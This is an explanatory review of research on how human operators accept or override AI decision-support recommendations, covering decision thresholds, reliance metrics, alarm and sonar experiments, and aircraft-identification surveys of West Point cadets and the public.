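# How individual operators respond to AI confidence levels, and who overrides the recommendation

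## Confidence scores, thresholds and overrides: what is measured

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a recommendation or prediction but leaves the decision to them. Doctors and judges use such systems, and armed forces want them too, especially at the operational level of war. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that commanders at that level have to combine a lot of information quickly and make life-and-death decisions based on it. Many of these systems show a confidence score beside the recommendation, which states how likely the output is to be right, either as a probability or as a verbal grade such as "high". The operator, the person using the system, then accepts the recommendation or overrides it by making a final decision that goes against it.

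Two operators at identical consoles might each see a radar track that the system labels hostile with a confidence score of 80%. One accepts the label and the other overrides it. One of them may have made a mistake, or one may trust machines more than the other does. They may also have different evidence about the track, or face different consequences if they are wrong, in which case both decisions can be sound. Researchers studying how operators respond to confidence have to distinguish between these explanations, but the obvious statistics do this poorly.

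The system threshold, chosen by designers or commanders, is the confidence score at which the system issues a recommendation or an alarm. Below that score the system withholds its advice (abstention). The operator threshold is the confidence score at which a given person starts to accept recommendations. Suppose the system threshold is 70%, operator A starts to accept at 50% and operator B at 80%. Both receive a recommendation at 75%, which A accepts and B overrides. If the commander raises the system threshold to 80%, the two operators will look the same in the records, although neither has changed. CSET advises commanders to prepare their forces to adapt software settings as conditions and risk tolerance change. The system threshold is one such setting, but the operator threshold is not, and a commander can only infer it from what the operator does.

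### The acceptance rule

Let p be the operator's probability that the recommendation is right, after taking account of the score and everything else the operator knows. Let Ka be the cost of accepting a wrong recommendation and Kr the cost of rejecting a right one. Correct decisions cost nothing. Accepting goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × Ka. Rejecting goes wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × Kr. Accepting is cheaper when (1 − p) × Ka < p × Kr, and that rearranges to:

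p > Ka / (Ka + Kr)

Medicine has used this rule for half a century. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study in rural Burkina Faso, traces the idea to a 1975 article by Pauker and Kassirer. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) give the example of a treatment whose benefit to the sick is nine times its harm to the healthy, which a doctor should give whenever the probability of disease exceeds 10%. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) derive the same kind of threshold for a judge deciding on bail, using the probability of a bad outcome instead of the probability of disease.

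For the radar track, a score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 that the label is right. One operator has independent evidence that points the other way by 3 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives 4/1 × 1/3 = 4/3, so the probability p that the label is right is 4/7, or about 0.57. If the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the operator threshold is 0.5 and the operator accepts the label. If accepting a wrong label is four times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the threshold is 0.8 and the operator overrides. In a hundred such cases the label would be right about 57 times, so overriding every time would cause 57 units of harm, while accepting every time would cause 43 × 4 = 172. The operator is therefore correct to override in these cases, even though the rejected label is right more often than it is wrong.

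The 0.8 threshold applies to p. It is also the threshold on the confidence score only if the operator takes the score at face value and has no other evidence. With evidence of 3 to 1 against the recommendation, the same operator needs a score of about 92% (odds of 12 to 1) to accept it, and with equally strong evidence in favor, 57% is enough. An operator whose view of the costs never changes will therefore accept at different scores on different cases, and the operator threshold that a researcher estimates from a record of decisions is an average over whatever evidence that person had.

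Rejecting a recommendation can also take effort. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, treat a recommendation as a label plus a confidence value, which the user can either accept or reject by solving the task unaided. A correct answer earns one unit and a wrong one incurs a penalty. The lowest confidence at which the user should accept is the user's own accuracy minus effort / (1 + penalty). With a penalty of one, a user who never makes mistakes but spends half a unit of effort should accept from 75% upwards. If the effort is 0.2 units, a user who is right 90% of the time should accept from 80%, while a less skilled user who is right 70% of the time should accept more recommendations, starting at 60%.

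Setting the threshold this way assumes that operators know how accurate they are. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures the error in participants' self-assessment as the number of answers they believe they got right minus the number they did get right. An operator who overestimates their own accuracy will set the threshold too high by the same amount.

Employers and courts can also move the threshold. McLaughlin and Spiess add a penalty, such as an audit or a public backlash, for being wrong after overriding the advice. This penalty is added to Kr in the notation above. If both costs are one and the penalty is one, the threshold falls from a half to a third, and the operator follows some advice they think is probably wrong. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) analyses the opposite pressure. When evaluators can see that a worker used AI and mark her down for it, she keeps her own answer in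 a range of cases where the AI's would be more accurate. The same person would have a different threshold in each of these two organisations, even with no change in skill or trust.

People seem to decide roughly this way. Djulbegovic and colleagues gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, written cases of pulmonary embolism and leukaemia with varying benefits and harms. The higher the ratio of benefit to harm, the more participants chose to treat. This was an easy test, because the materials had told participants what the rule implied for the base case. Even so, a model that combined the calculation with regret and intuition fitted their choices better than the calculation alone.

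*A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* (Boland and Lehmann, 2010) derives each physician's treatment threshold without asking anyone for a probability. Glaucoma specialists read 50 simulated cases of raised eye pressure and said how likely they were to recommend treatment. The researchers used a published formula to calculate the five-year risk of glaucoma in each case, which the physicians did not see. The threshold was the risk at which a physician was equally likely to recommend for and against treatment. Across 56 physicians, it averaged 23% and most commonly fell between 10% and 20%, but some physicians would treat nearly every case and others almost none. Three never recommended treatment, so the researchers assigned them somewhat arbitrary values. The study involved no AI, and the physicians were all specialists in one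 disease reading identical files.

There is less evidence that people actually multiply the odds. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 US residents to judge from photographs whether people were over 21, then showed them an AI recommendation of "more likely" over or under, without a confidence score, and let them revise. Participants changed their beliefs more when the advice contradicted a near-certain first belief than when they had been undecided. Multiplying the odds would have the opposite effect, since evidence of 3 to 1 raises a belief of 50% to 75% but a belief of 2% only to about 6%. Participants also differed in how sure they had to be at first for confirming advice to have no effect. The 0.57 in the radar example is therefore what an operator ought to believe, and actual operators' beliefs will differ from it in different ways.

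### What a calibrated score leaves out

The rule needs calibrated scores, meaning that stated confidence matches actual accuracy. If a system is calibrated, about 80% of the outputs it marks 80% are right. If only 60% of them are right, it is sensible for an operator to discount the system's scores.

A system can be perfectly calibrated and still give the operator no way to pick out its mistakes, for example if it marks every output 80% and is right 80% of the time. Such a system lacks what *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls metacognitive sensitivity, a separation between its confidence when it is right and its confidence when it is wrong.

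Calibration is also an average over cases that may look different to the operator. Suppose 100 outputs are marked 80% and 80 of them are right. The operator has doubts about 40 of the outputs. The system is right in 24 of those 40 (60%) and in 56 of the other 60 (93%). The 80% score is accurate across all 100 outputs, but it is too high for the ones the operator doubts and too low for the rest. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) shows that in some situations a rational person can never decide optimally from calibrated scores, because the scores don't line up with that person's own confidence. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested the idea on 703 people playing an online card game and found that AI assistance helped them more when the scores aligned more closely with their own confidence. Two operators with different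 private knowledge can therefore get different value from the same well-calibrated score.

### Counting acceptance

How often the final decision matches the recommendation is easiest to count, but it mostly measures how often the operator would have made the same decision anyway. Suppose an operator's first answer matches the advice in 80 of 100 cases, and the operator switches to the advice in 5 of the remaining 20. The operator yielded in a quarter of the disagreements, but the final agreement rate of 85% makes them look deferential.

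*Knowing About Knowing* reports an agreement fraction and, separately, a switch fraction, where switching means changing one's first answer after seeing the recommendation. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance as the probability that the final decision follows the AI, given that the AI and the person's own judgement differ. Reliance is undefined when the two agree. This measure requires recording the operator's answer before the advice appears. An experimenter can require that step, but a log of final decisions doesn't contain the initial answer.

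The next step is to split acceptance by whether the advice was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names the four possible results when a first answer and the advice conflict and one of them is correct:

| First answer | Advice | Operator switches | Operator keeps first answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | Correct AI reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

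When operators give no answer before seeing the AI's advice, researchers can still sort overrides by whether the advice was right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calls rejecting wrong advice a corrective override and rejecting right advice a detrimental override.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of such figures among these works. It pools ten datasets on tasks from skin cancer to deepfakes, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. People's own judgement conflicted with the AI's in about a third of cases. They adopted the opposing advice 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. Berger and colleagues interpret the two rates using signal detection theory, which separates a general readiness to accept advice from the ability to tell right advice from wrong. Applying the standard formulas to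 these pooled rates gives a discrimination score of about 0.4, where zero would mean no ability at all, and shows a clear lean towards rejection.

The AI was right in roughly 62% of the conflicts, so people who always followed it would have been correct in roughly 62%. The same calculation gives about 52% for the people in the data. They showed some skill at telling good advice from bad, but their reluctance to take advice lowered their accuracy more than that skill raised it.

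Researchers commonly describe misplaced reliance as automation bias, which is following a system's advice more than its accuracy warrants, or algorithm aversion, which is rejecting it more than its accuracy warrants. Experiments usually use simpler measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) gives the common definitions: over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. These measures can misclassify operators who rely on the system appropriately. An operator who has no evidence beyond a calibrated score of 80%, and for whom wrongly accepting is as bad as wrongly rejecting, should accept every recommendation, including the wrong ones. Counting the wrong advice followed would give this operator the worst possible score for automation bias. The operator in the radar example, who rightly overrides and rejects 57 correct labels in a hundred,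 would appear strongly algorithm-averse.

Guo and colleagues object to the usual definitions on these grounds. They cite studies in which people with AI advice did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they relied on it too little. Yet the case-by-case count attributed the losses to accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they relied on it too much. Guo and colleagues instead compare the operator with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information. Part of the operator's shortfall comes from accepting advice too often or too rarely overall. To measure the rest, they hold the number of acceptances fixed and calculate how much better the operator would have done by accepting advice in the right cases. The method needs enough data to work out what the ideal decision-maker would do, which is realistic in an experiment with known answers but much harder elsewhere. Still, it seems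 fairer for comparing individuals, because it measures operators against what they could have known.

### One line per operator

None of the measures so far uses the confidence score itself. To see how a person responds to it, analysts can fit a logistic model, which relates the log-odds of accepting to the score:

log-odds of accepting = intercept + slope × score

Each operator gets an intercept and a slope. The intercept is a general readiness to accept, and the slope is sensitivity to the confidence score. The operator threshold is the score at which acceptance and override are equally likely. Here are three invented operators, with the score counted in steps of ten points from 70%:

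| Operator | Intercept | Slope | Accepts at 60% | Accepts at 80% | Accepts at 90% | Operator threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 82% | 88% | 50% |
| B | −1 | 1 | 12% | 50% | 73% | 80% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% | None |

If the scores were spread around a centre of 70%, A and C would accept nearly the same share of recommendations, so raw acceptance rates would not show that C ignores the score. Improving the system's calibration might help B considerably but would not help C.

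The model describes how operators respond but doesn't explain why. The consequences of errors, private evidence and distrust all affect the intercept, so a low intercept shows that B requires more confidence before accepting a recommendation, but not the reason. A shallow slope may mean that the operator ignores the score, or that they have strong evidence of their own that varies from case to case and often outweighs it. Asking operators how sure they were before they saw the advice helps somewhat. In a post hoc analysis, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each step up a five-point scale of initial confidence multiplied the odds of adopting opposing AI advice by 0.58. If analysts leave initial confidence out of the model, they will mistake some of that effect for a trait of the operator.

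### How much of the spread is chance

Suppose every operator in a unit has the same 25% chance of overriding any recommendation, and each sees 20 recommendations. The standard deviation of an observed override rate is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 20), or about 0.097, so the range within two standard deviations of 25% is about 6% to 44%. Someone who ranked the operators by these rates could easily mistake chance variation for differences in caution or compliance, and send the wrong people for retraining. With 200 recommendations each, the range narrows to about 19% to 31%.

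Real differences between operators add to this noise, so subtracting the variance expected from chance gives an estimate of how much operators truly differ. Suppose the observed override rates average 25% and have a standard deviation of 0.15. The observed variance is 0.0225, and chance alone would produce 0.0094. Subtracting leaves 0.0131, which a small correction raises to 0.0138 because operators with differing true rates carry slightly less noise on average. The square root, about 0.12, is the standard deviation of the operators' true rates. In this example the operators do differ, but chance accounts for roughly two fifths of the observed variance.

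Trial noise can hide real differences between people. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* (Rouder, Kumar and Haaf, 2023) examined 24 tasks that test how well people suppress a habitual response, and found trial noise about eight times as large as the true variation between people. Override rates needn't be that noisy, since those tasks look for small differences in reaction time.

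Slopes are harder to estimate reliably than rates, because a slope compares conditions and includes the noise from both. Rouder and Haaf (2021), in *Are There Reliable Qualitative Individual Difference in Cognition?*, give an example from the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word and are slower when the word names a different colour. In one dataset, nine participants appeared to show the effect in reverse. After a hierarchical model, which treats each person's true effect as a draw from a population, separated out the trial noise, it seemed likely that everyone showed the effect in the normal direction. An operator who appears to accept more recommendations at low confidence than at high may also just reflect noise. Rouder and Mehrvarz (2026), in *Random-effects psychophysics for studying individual differences in perception and cognition*, let people vary on only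 one parameter per task when each person has few trials, because such data cannot support more. Twenty recommendations might be enough to estimate a rough intercept for an operator, but are unlikely to be enough to estimate a slope as well.

Between-operator variation is what remains after removing the effects of chance and of differences in the cases. An operator whose shift brings murkier sensor returns will override more often than a colleague on a clear day, and the records will make this look like a difference in temperament. An experimenter can give everyone the same cases. In the field, analysts need either near-random assignment of cases or a measure of each case's difficulty. With enough decisions per person, they can check the remaining variation by splitting each person's cases in two and comparing the halves, or by pulling extreme override rates towards the group average. Where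 outcomes are on record, they can also check whether the overrides improved them.

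## Alarms and sonar: how operators settle on different strategies

An alarm is one of the simplest decision-support systems. It reduces an internal confidence score to sound or silence, depending on whether the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real threats but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite.

*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a University of Michigan dissertation, gives the example of an alarm that monitors 100 events, 40 of them real threats. It catches 32 of the threats and also sounds for 24 of the 60 harmless events. The first row of the table shows that alarm. The other two rows show what would happen if its designers raised the threshold without improving the sensor, assuming that the scores for threats and harmless events follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

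| Threshold | Threats caught | Threats missed | False alarms | Correct silences | Alarms that are right | Silences that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 32 | 8 | 24 | 36 | 57% | 82% |
| Middle | 28 | 12 | 18 | 42 | 61% | 78% |
| High | 24 | 16 | 12 | 48 | 67% | 75% |

A higher threshold makes an alarm more believable and its silence less believable. Researchers therefore measure both compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which is not acting when it is silent (a narrower meaning than in the previous section). In theory, false alarms reduce compliance, because people stop believing the alarm, and misses reduce reliance.

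Dixon and colleagues (2007), whose experiment Schuler reviews, gave one group an aid whose only errors were misses and another group an aid whose only errors were false alarms. Misses affected only reliance, but false alarms affected both reliance and compliance. People may also be more sensitive to misses than to false alarms. In a simulated chemical plant, Gérard and Manzey (2010) found that blind compliance fell by about 25% when the share of correct alarms dropped from 90% to 70%. Blind reliance fell by as much when the share of correct silences dropped only from 98% to 93%.

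### Following, checking and ignoring

Instead of accepting or overriding a recommendation, operators can often check for themselves, which Schuler calls cross-checking. Schuler pooled 22 studies in which people used an imperfect alarm while doing a second task. The more often the aid was right, the more people followed it blindly and the less they cross-checked. The trend lines for these two behaviors cross at about 70% accuracy for alarms and 60% for silences, which Schuler interprets as the thresholds at which operators switch from checking to following.

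These thresholds describe group averages and may not match those of individual operators. The lines would cross at 70% if every operator changed strategy there, but also if equal numbers of people always checked and always followed at that accuracy. The checking rates come from only three articles for alarms and two for silences.

Schuler's own experiment suggests that people do split up like this. In it, 125 university students played drone operators for 100 ten-second trials. They earned up to 10 points a trial for keeping a drifting circle on target with a joystick, and up to 5 for correctly reporting whether any of four images contained a person. They could see only one display at a time, so checking the images meant neglecting the circle. An automated aid signaled at the start of each trial whether a threat was present, and participants learned afterwards whether they had been right.

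All five groups of 25 participants had the same alarm, which caught 80% of threats and sounded on 40% of harmless trials. Schuler varied the number of threats between groups, from 10 to 50 per 100 trials. As threats became more common, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 18% to 67%, and the share of silences that were correct fell from 96% to 75%. Participants had to learn these rates from experience. Since the alarm's threshold stayed fixed, the experiment shows how people respond to an alarm's track record, which changing the threshold would also alter.

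By the last 25 trials, many participants were treating at least 90% of alarms the same way:

| Alarms that were right | Followed blindly | Cross-checked | Ignored blindly | No fixed strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18% | 0 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| 33% | 1 | 7 | 3 | 14 |
| 46% | 4 | 13 | 0 | 8 |
| 57% | 8 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| 67% | 7 | 7 | 0 | 11 |

In the bottom row, participants followed an average of 54% of alarms blindly and checked 44%, but seven people followed nearly every alarm and another seven checked nearly every one.

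Some of this could be luck, since each person in that group heard only about 15 alarms in a quarter of the experiment. An operator whose true rate of following alarms was 80% would pass 90% about one time in six. But the operators differed by much more than chance would explain. If all 25 had shared the average rate of 54%, each would have had less than a one in 500 chance of passing 90%, and seven did.

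Practice changed people's strategies but did not make them more alike. Across the five groups, the number who checked nearly every alarm fell from 59 in the first quarter to 45 in the last, while the number who blindly relied on nearly every silence rose from 12 to 45. In the group whose alarms were right 18% of the time, the number who ignored nearly all of them rose from zero to six, while the number who checked nearly all of them fell only from 11 to 10. In the group with the most accurate alarms, the number of people with a fixed strategy for alarms rose from 11 to 14.

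Past experience can also lead operators who now have identical equipment to use it differently. In another experiment that Schuler reviews (Hutchinson and colleagues, 2022), participants classified underwater vessels with an aid whose accuracy changed partway through. Their use of the aid rose only slowly when it improved, and fell by more when it got worse.

Under Schuler's scoring, a correct report was worth 5 points, and participants scored 3.97 fewer joystick points on trials where they checked. Checking an alarm therefore earned a net of about 1 point. Without checking, following an alarm that is right 67% of the time earned about 3.3 points, and ignoring one that is right 18% of the time earned about 4.1. On these figures, habitual checkers lost points by checking.

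The 3.97 figure is probably too high, though. Participants checked more in the early trials, when they were also worse with the joystick, so some of the difference reflects inexperience. Still, the true figure would have to be below about 1.7 points for checking to beat following in the group with the most accurate alarms. The bigger problem is that participants who missed a threat lost nothing beyond the 5 points they failed to earn. If a miss could sink a ship, the acceptance rule would produce a different result, and operators who habitually check might perform best.

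Telling everyone how accurate the alarm is doesn't make them behave alike either. In a second experiment with the 67% alarm, Schuler gave 26 students no accuracy figures, 26 the figures as percentages and 26 the figures as frequencies. In the last quarter, seven, eight and seven students in these groups, respectively, followed nearly every alarm, while seven, seven and four checked nearly every alarm. Frequencies seemed to encourage students to rely on the alarm's silences. Ten students in that group relied on nearly every silence, compared with five and four in the other groups.

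Which figure people get matters more. Schuler reanalysed an earlier experiment with an aid that was right in 54% of its alarms and 92% of its silences, or 74% overall. Of 20 participants who knew only the overall figure, two blindly relied on nearly every silence in the second half of the experiment. Of 20 who knew the two separate figures, 14 did. All of these figures described the aid in general rather than a particular case, so they are cruder than a confidence score. But the results suggest that operators given a single accuracy figure have to guess which of the system's outputs to believe, and that their guesses differ.

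### Trust as an explanation

Schuler collected a trust rating after every trial. The ratings were higher in groups with more reliable aids, but they explain little about how behaviour changed. In the group whose alarms were right 18% of the time, the share of alarms that participants blindly ignored rose from 8% to 36%, while average trust was 48 out of 100 in both the first quarter and the last. Schuler suggests that individual changes in trust may have cancelled out. A single rating also combines trust in the aid's alarms, which participants were learning to ignore, with trust in its silences, which they were learning to believe.

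*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) used a running trust rating in an F-16 simulator. The participants were 14 military pilots, who averaged about 1,600 flight hours, and 14 people with little or no flying experience. Each flew four missions against enemy air defences with the help of four drones. A cockpit tablet combined the drones' sensor data into a confidence score, from 0 to 100%, that each track was a real target and not a decoy. Under the rules of engagement, a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. Much like Schuler's students, participants could comply, reject the recommendation, or verify it by opening the individual drones' readings.

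Every participant flew with both accurate scores and scores the experimenters had made misleading. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet whenever they liked, and the rating scale blinked if 45 seconds passed without an entry. Hartzler and colleagues (2023) had earlier tested this measure, the Continuous Online Numerical Score, on people controlling search-and-rescue drones, and found it diagnostic of whether they complied with, verified or rejected a recommendation. Scielzo and Lin report that their results confirmed its diagnostic power.

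That makes the score useful as a measurement, but it doesn't establish that trust causes compliance. A pilot who has just caught a misleading score may lower their trust rating because they rejected that score. The link could also arise because trusting people comply more than distrustful people, or because the same person complies more when their trust is high. Only the second would help Scielzo and Lin, who want displays that adjust to a pilot's trust during a mission. Each mission had five tracks, so a participant judged at most 20 in total, too few to estimate reliably how that person's compliance changes with their trust.

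### Self-confidence as an explanation

Operators' trust in the machine may matter less than how it compares with their trust in themselves. A sonar experiment measured both kinds of trust. Fifty psychology students looked for mines in 340 images of the seabed with an automated target recognition system. They first marked where they thought a mine was, or that there was none, then saw the advice and gave a final answer. They also received advice from a supposedly human "co-commander", whose answers were part of the computer program. After the training trials, they got no feedback on their accuracy.

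The automated aid was wrong on 30.6% of images for everyone, but the researchers varied the kind of mistake. For one group, it gave false alarms on 25% of images and missed mines on 5.6%, and for the other, these figures were reversed. The co-commander was right about 73% of the time and made equal numbers of false alarms and misses.

Trust in the aid declined over the three blocks of trials by about the same amount in both groups. Self-confidence rose steadily in the group whose aid mostly missed mines, but showed no reliable change in the group whose aid mostly gave false alarms. The researchers suggest that people who spotted mines the aid had missed took this as a sign of their own skill. That is plausible but untested, especially since participants never found out whether those objects were mines. Participants with the miss-prone aid also trusted the co-commander more, though the difference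 was barely statistically significant.

The decline in trust and the rise in self-confidence are changes in the same people over time, while the effect of error type is a difference between two groups. Neither comparison shows that more confident people override more. The researchers recorded the first and final answers needed to count switching, but they kept those results for a separate publication. Participants also had two advisers, and when the advisers disagreed on whether there was a mine, the participant's first answer always had a two-to-one majority, which gave even an unconfident person a reason to keep it.

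An exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* linked higher initial confidence with less switching to the AI's answer. The 27 participants, all master's students, solved visual puzzles. In the 206 trials where their first answer differed from the AI's, they adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they rated their initial confidence lowest (1) and 35.9% of the time when they rated it highest (5).

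The result leaves open whether confident people switch less or whether everyone switches less on puzzles they feel sure about. Suppose half the participants always rated their confidence at 1 and switched, and the other half always rated it at 5 and didn't. The pooled figures would show a steep decline in switching as confidence rose, even though nobody's behaviour varied from puzzle to puzzle. The statistical model allowed for repeated answers from the same person when calculating margins of error, but it didn't separate these two effects. An analyst could separate them by entering each person's average confidence and each rating's difference from that average as separate predictors. The study would offer little data for this, since each of its two blocks ended at the fourth disagreement, so nobody could contribute more than eight.

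Keeping a confident answer when the AI disagreed wasn't necessarily a mistake. The display showed a historical accuracy of 76% for the AI, but based on the published percentages, the AI was right in only 108 of the 206 disagreements, or 52%.

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, measured people's confidence in themselves and in the AI separately. In their first study, 200 Americans planned four events, such as a camping trip and an office recruitment event, and could ask for a plan written by ChatGPT. Of these, 126 asked every time and 16 never did. A rise of one standard deviation in self-confidence cut the odds of asking to about a fifth, while the same rise in confidence in the AI multiplied them by about five. More self-confident people also copied less of the advice they received.

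Those estimates again combine differences between people with changes in one person from event to event. But Colombatto and colleagues also compared people by the share of events on which each person asked for advice. Those who considered themselves good at planning events asked less often, and those who found the AI helpful asked more often. Neither attitude reliably predicted how much of the advice a person used. This suggests that stable differences between people may have more effect on whether they consult a system than on what they do with its answer. However, participants gave these ratings at the end, so the task could have influenced them.

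Asking for help with a camping trip is quite different from overriding a sonar contact, and advice can also affect confidence. In a second study, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not, and receiving it raised their confidence in both the AI and themselves. An operator's self-confidence may therefore result partly from earlier advice. The puzzle study reduces this problem because participants rated their confidence before seeing each AI answer, although the AI's answers to earlier puzzles could still have influenced their ratings.

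## Identifying aircraft: West Point cadets and the public in nine countries

Laboratory studies with a few dozen students or pilots are too small to show which personal characteristics go with accepting advice. Two linked experiments used larger samples and a military task, identifying aircraft. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final article 2024) reports a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 702 people from that survey with 236 cadets of similar age and education at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who did the same task in May 2025.

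### The task

Participants had to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. Three features distinguished the two: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. Everyone began with five practice trials that had clear pictures, no time limit and immediate feedback. Ten harder trials followed, with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft obscured. In the last five, one of the three features could be completely hidden, so participants could not always identify the aircraft from the picture.

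After participants first identified an aircraft, a "team member" offered an identification. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as "still undergoing testing". The screen reminded participants of their first answer, and they could keep it or switch. There were eight combinations of adviser, description and correct or incorrect advice. In a ninth condition, the team could not be reached and the first answer stood. The conditions varied at random from trial to trial, so the same person could read that the AI was extensively tested on one trial and still in testing on the next.

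In both papers, "high confidence" and "low confidence" are labels for verbal descriptions of how much testing the adviser had been through, with no information about the aircraft on the screen. Participants never saw a confidence score for a particular case, so the experiments cannot show how high a score must be before an operator follows the recommendation. They show whether people respond to an adviser's reputation, which is closer to the accuracy figures that Schuler gave students than to a score of 80% on a radar track.

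The advice was also as likely to be wrong as right under either description, which made it worthless in a two-choice task. Anyone who could do better than chance would have done best to ignore it. Participants couldn't know this, and they could reasonably expect more from a fully tested system. But because they had no accuracy figure, the experiments can't establish whether anyone relied on the advice to the right degree.

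### AI knowledge and switching

People in the 2022 survey changed their answer in 23% of the trials with advice. Horowitz and Kahn expected the rate to depend on how much people knew about AI. They predicted that people with no background would distrust AI, people with a little would overestimate it, and people with a lot would rely on it about as much as was warranted. The idea comes from the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own competence.

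The survey included an AI background score between 0 and 1 for each person. Two quiz questions made up a fifth of the score. Familiarity, such as having heard about AI in the news or from friends, made up two fifths, and experience, such as programming or using applications that contain AI, made up the other two fifths. Only 25 people in the survey got both quiz questions right. One question was about the types of AI, and the correct option was supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning. Someone can know that without knowing when an aircraft classifier is likely to fail.

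The results had roughly the expected shape. This is how often the fitted models predict that people would switch after advice from an AI:

| Measure | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Overall background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The rise in the last row is more secure than the fall. With the other predictors held fixed, the model for overall background is:

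log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289 × background − 1.547 × background²

This curve peaks at a background score of 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Three quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31, so most were on the rising part. The coefficients imply that the 16% at the end of the curve is the prediction for a score of 1, but nobody in the survey scored above about 0.9. At 0.9 the model predicts about 19%, nearly the same as for people with no background in AI. The unadjusted averages fit the theory better, since they peak at a score of around 0.2 and then decline.

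Half of the advice was right, so a person who switches more may also be correcting more mistakes. An appendix figure shows what share of switches after AI advice were corrections among people who scored below 60% in practice. The share rose from around 50% among those with the least AI background to nearly 70% among those with more. This is the survey's best evidence that knowing about AI helps people use it well, but the measure has a flaw. In a two-choice task, switching from a wrong first answer always corrects it, so people who made more mistakes to begin with would also have a higher share of corrections.

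Even at face value, the curve for overall background spans only nine percentage points, and the model explains very little of the variation in switching (its pseudo-R² is 0.007, where 1 would be a perfect fit). That figure would be low even if people differed a lot, because single yes-or-no decisions are noisy. Still, a commander could not use an AI background score to identify operators who over-rely on AI.

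Difficulty had a clearer effect. After AI advice, people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder trials. Those trials always came last, though, so tiredness or boredom may have contributed.

The findings on trust are harder to interpret. Horowitz and Kahn report that the description of the AI made little difference to people with below-average trust in AI, but people with above-average trust switched more when the AI was described as fully tested. They conclude that trust makes people readier to follow AI advice, but in all four of their models of switching after AI advice, the coefficient on attitudes to AI is negative, and in one it is significant at the 5% level. If a higher score means a more favourable attitude, people who liked AI switched slightly less often than others with the same background.

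After AI advice, people who got every practice trial wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people with a perfect score. Horowitz and Kahn treat the practice score as a measure of self-confidence, but it also measures skill, and skilled people have good reason to switch less.

Much of the public seems to have been guessing. Their average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, close to the 2.5 expected from pure guessing, even though the pictures were clear and there was no time limit.

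### Cadets against the matched public

The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77% right during practice compared with 52% for the matched public. Kahn and colleagues formed that comparison group from everyone in the 2022 survey who was 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets came from a compulsory international relations course, whose director emailed 529 of them and offered bonus points worth 0.1% of the course for completing the survey, regardless of accuracy. Calling a friendly aircraft an enemy had no worse consequences than the reverse, so the experiment provides little evidence of how cadets would weigh those two mistakes in an air defence post.

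The paper gives these switching rates:

| Adviser | Cadets | Matched public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

Cadets switched their answers less than the public overall, but the description of the adviser affected them more. The better description nearly doubled the cadets' odds of switching and left the public's almost unchanged. If we treat the description as a stand-in for a confidence score, cadets as a group were less likely to switch at low confidence and responded more strongly to an increase in confidence.

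Kahn and colleagues test the effect of the description within each group. Based on the published rates, the two effects differ by 3.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.4 if every trial counts as independent. Each person contributed several trials, so the true standard error is probably larger, but the difference is unlikely to be chance. It is less certain that the young public ignored the description. In the full 2022 survey, the better description raised switching after AI advice by only 1.7 points, and a sample of 702 could easily miss an effect of that size.

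Some civilians responded to the AI's description much as the cadets did. In the 2022 survey, people with a perfect practice score switched about 20% of the time for a fully tested AI and 16% for one still in testing, while people with low scores treated the two alike. Perhaps people who can do the task are more selective about advice because they have their own answer to weigh it against. That would explain why the cadets responded more strongly to the description, without relying on their military training.

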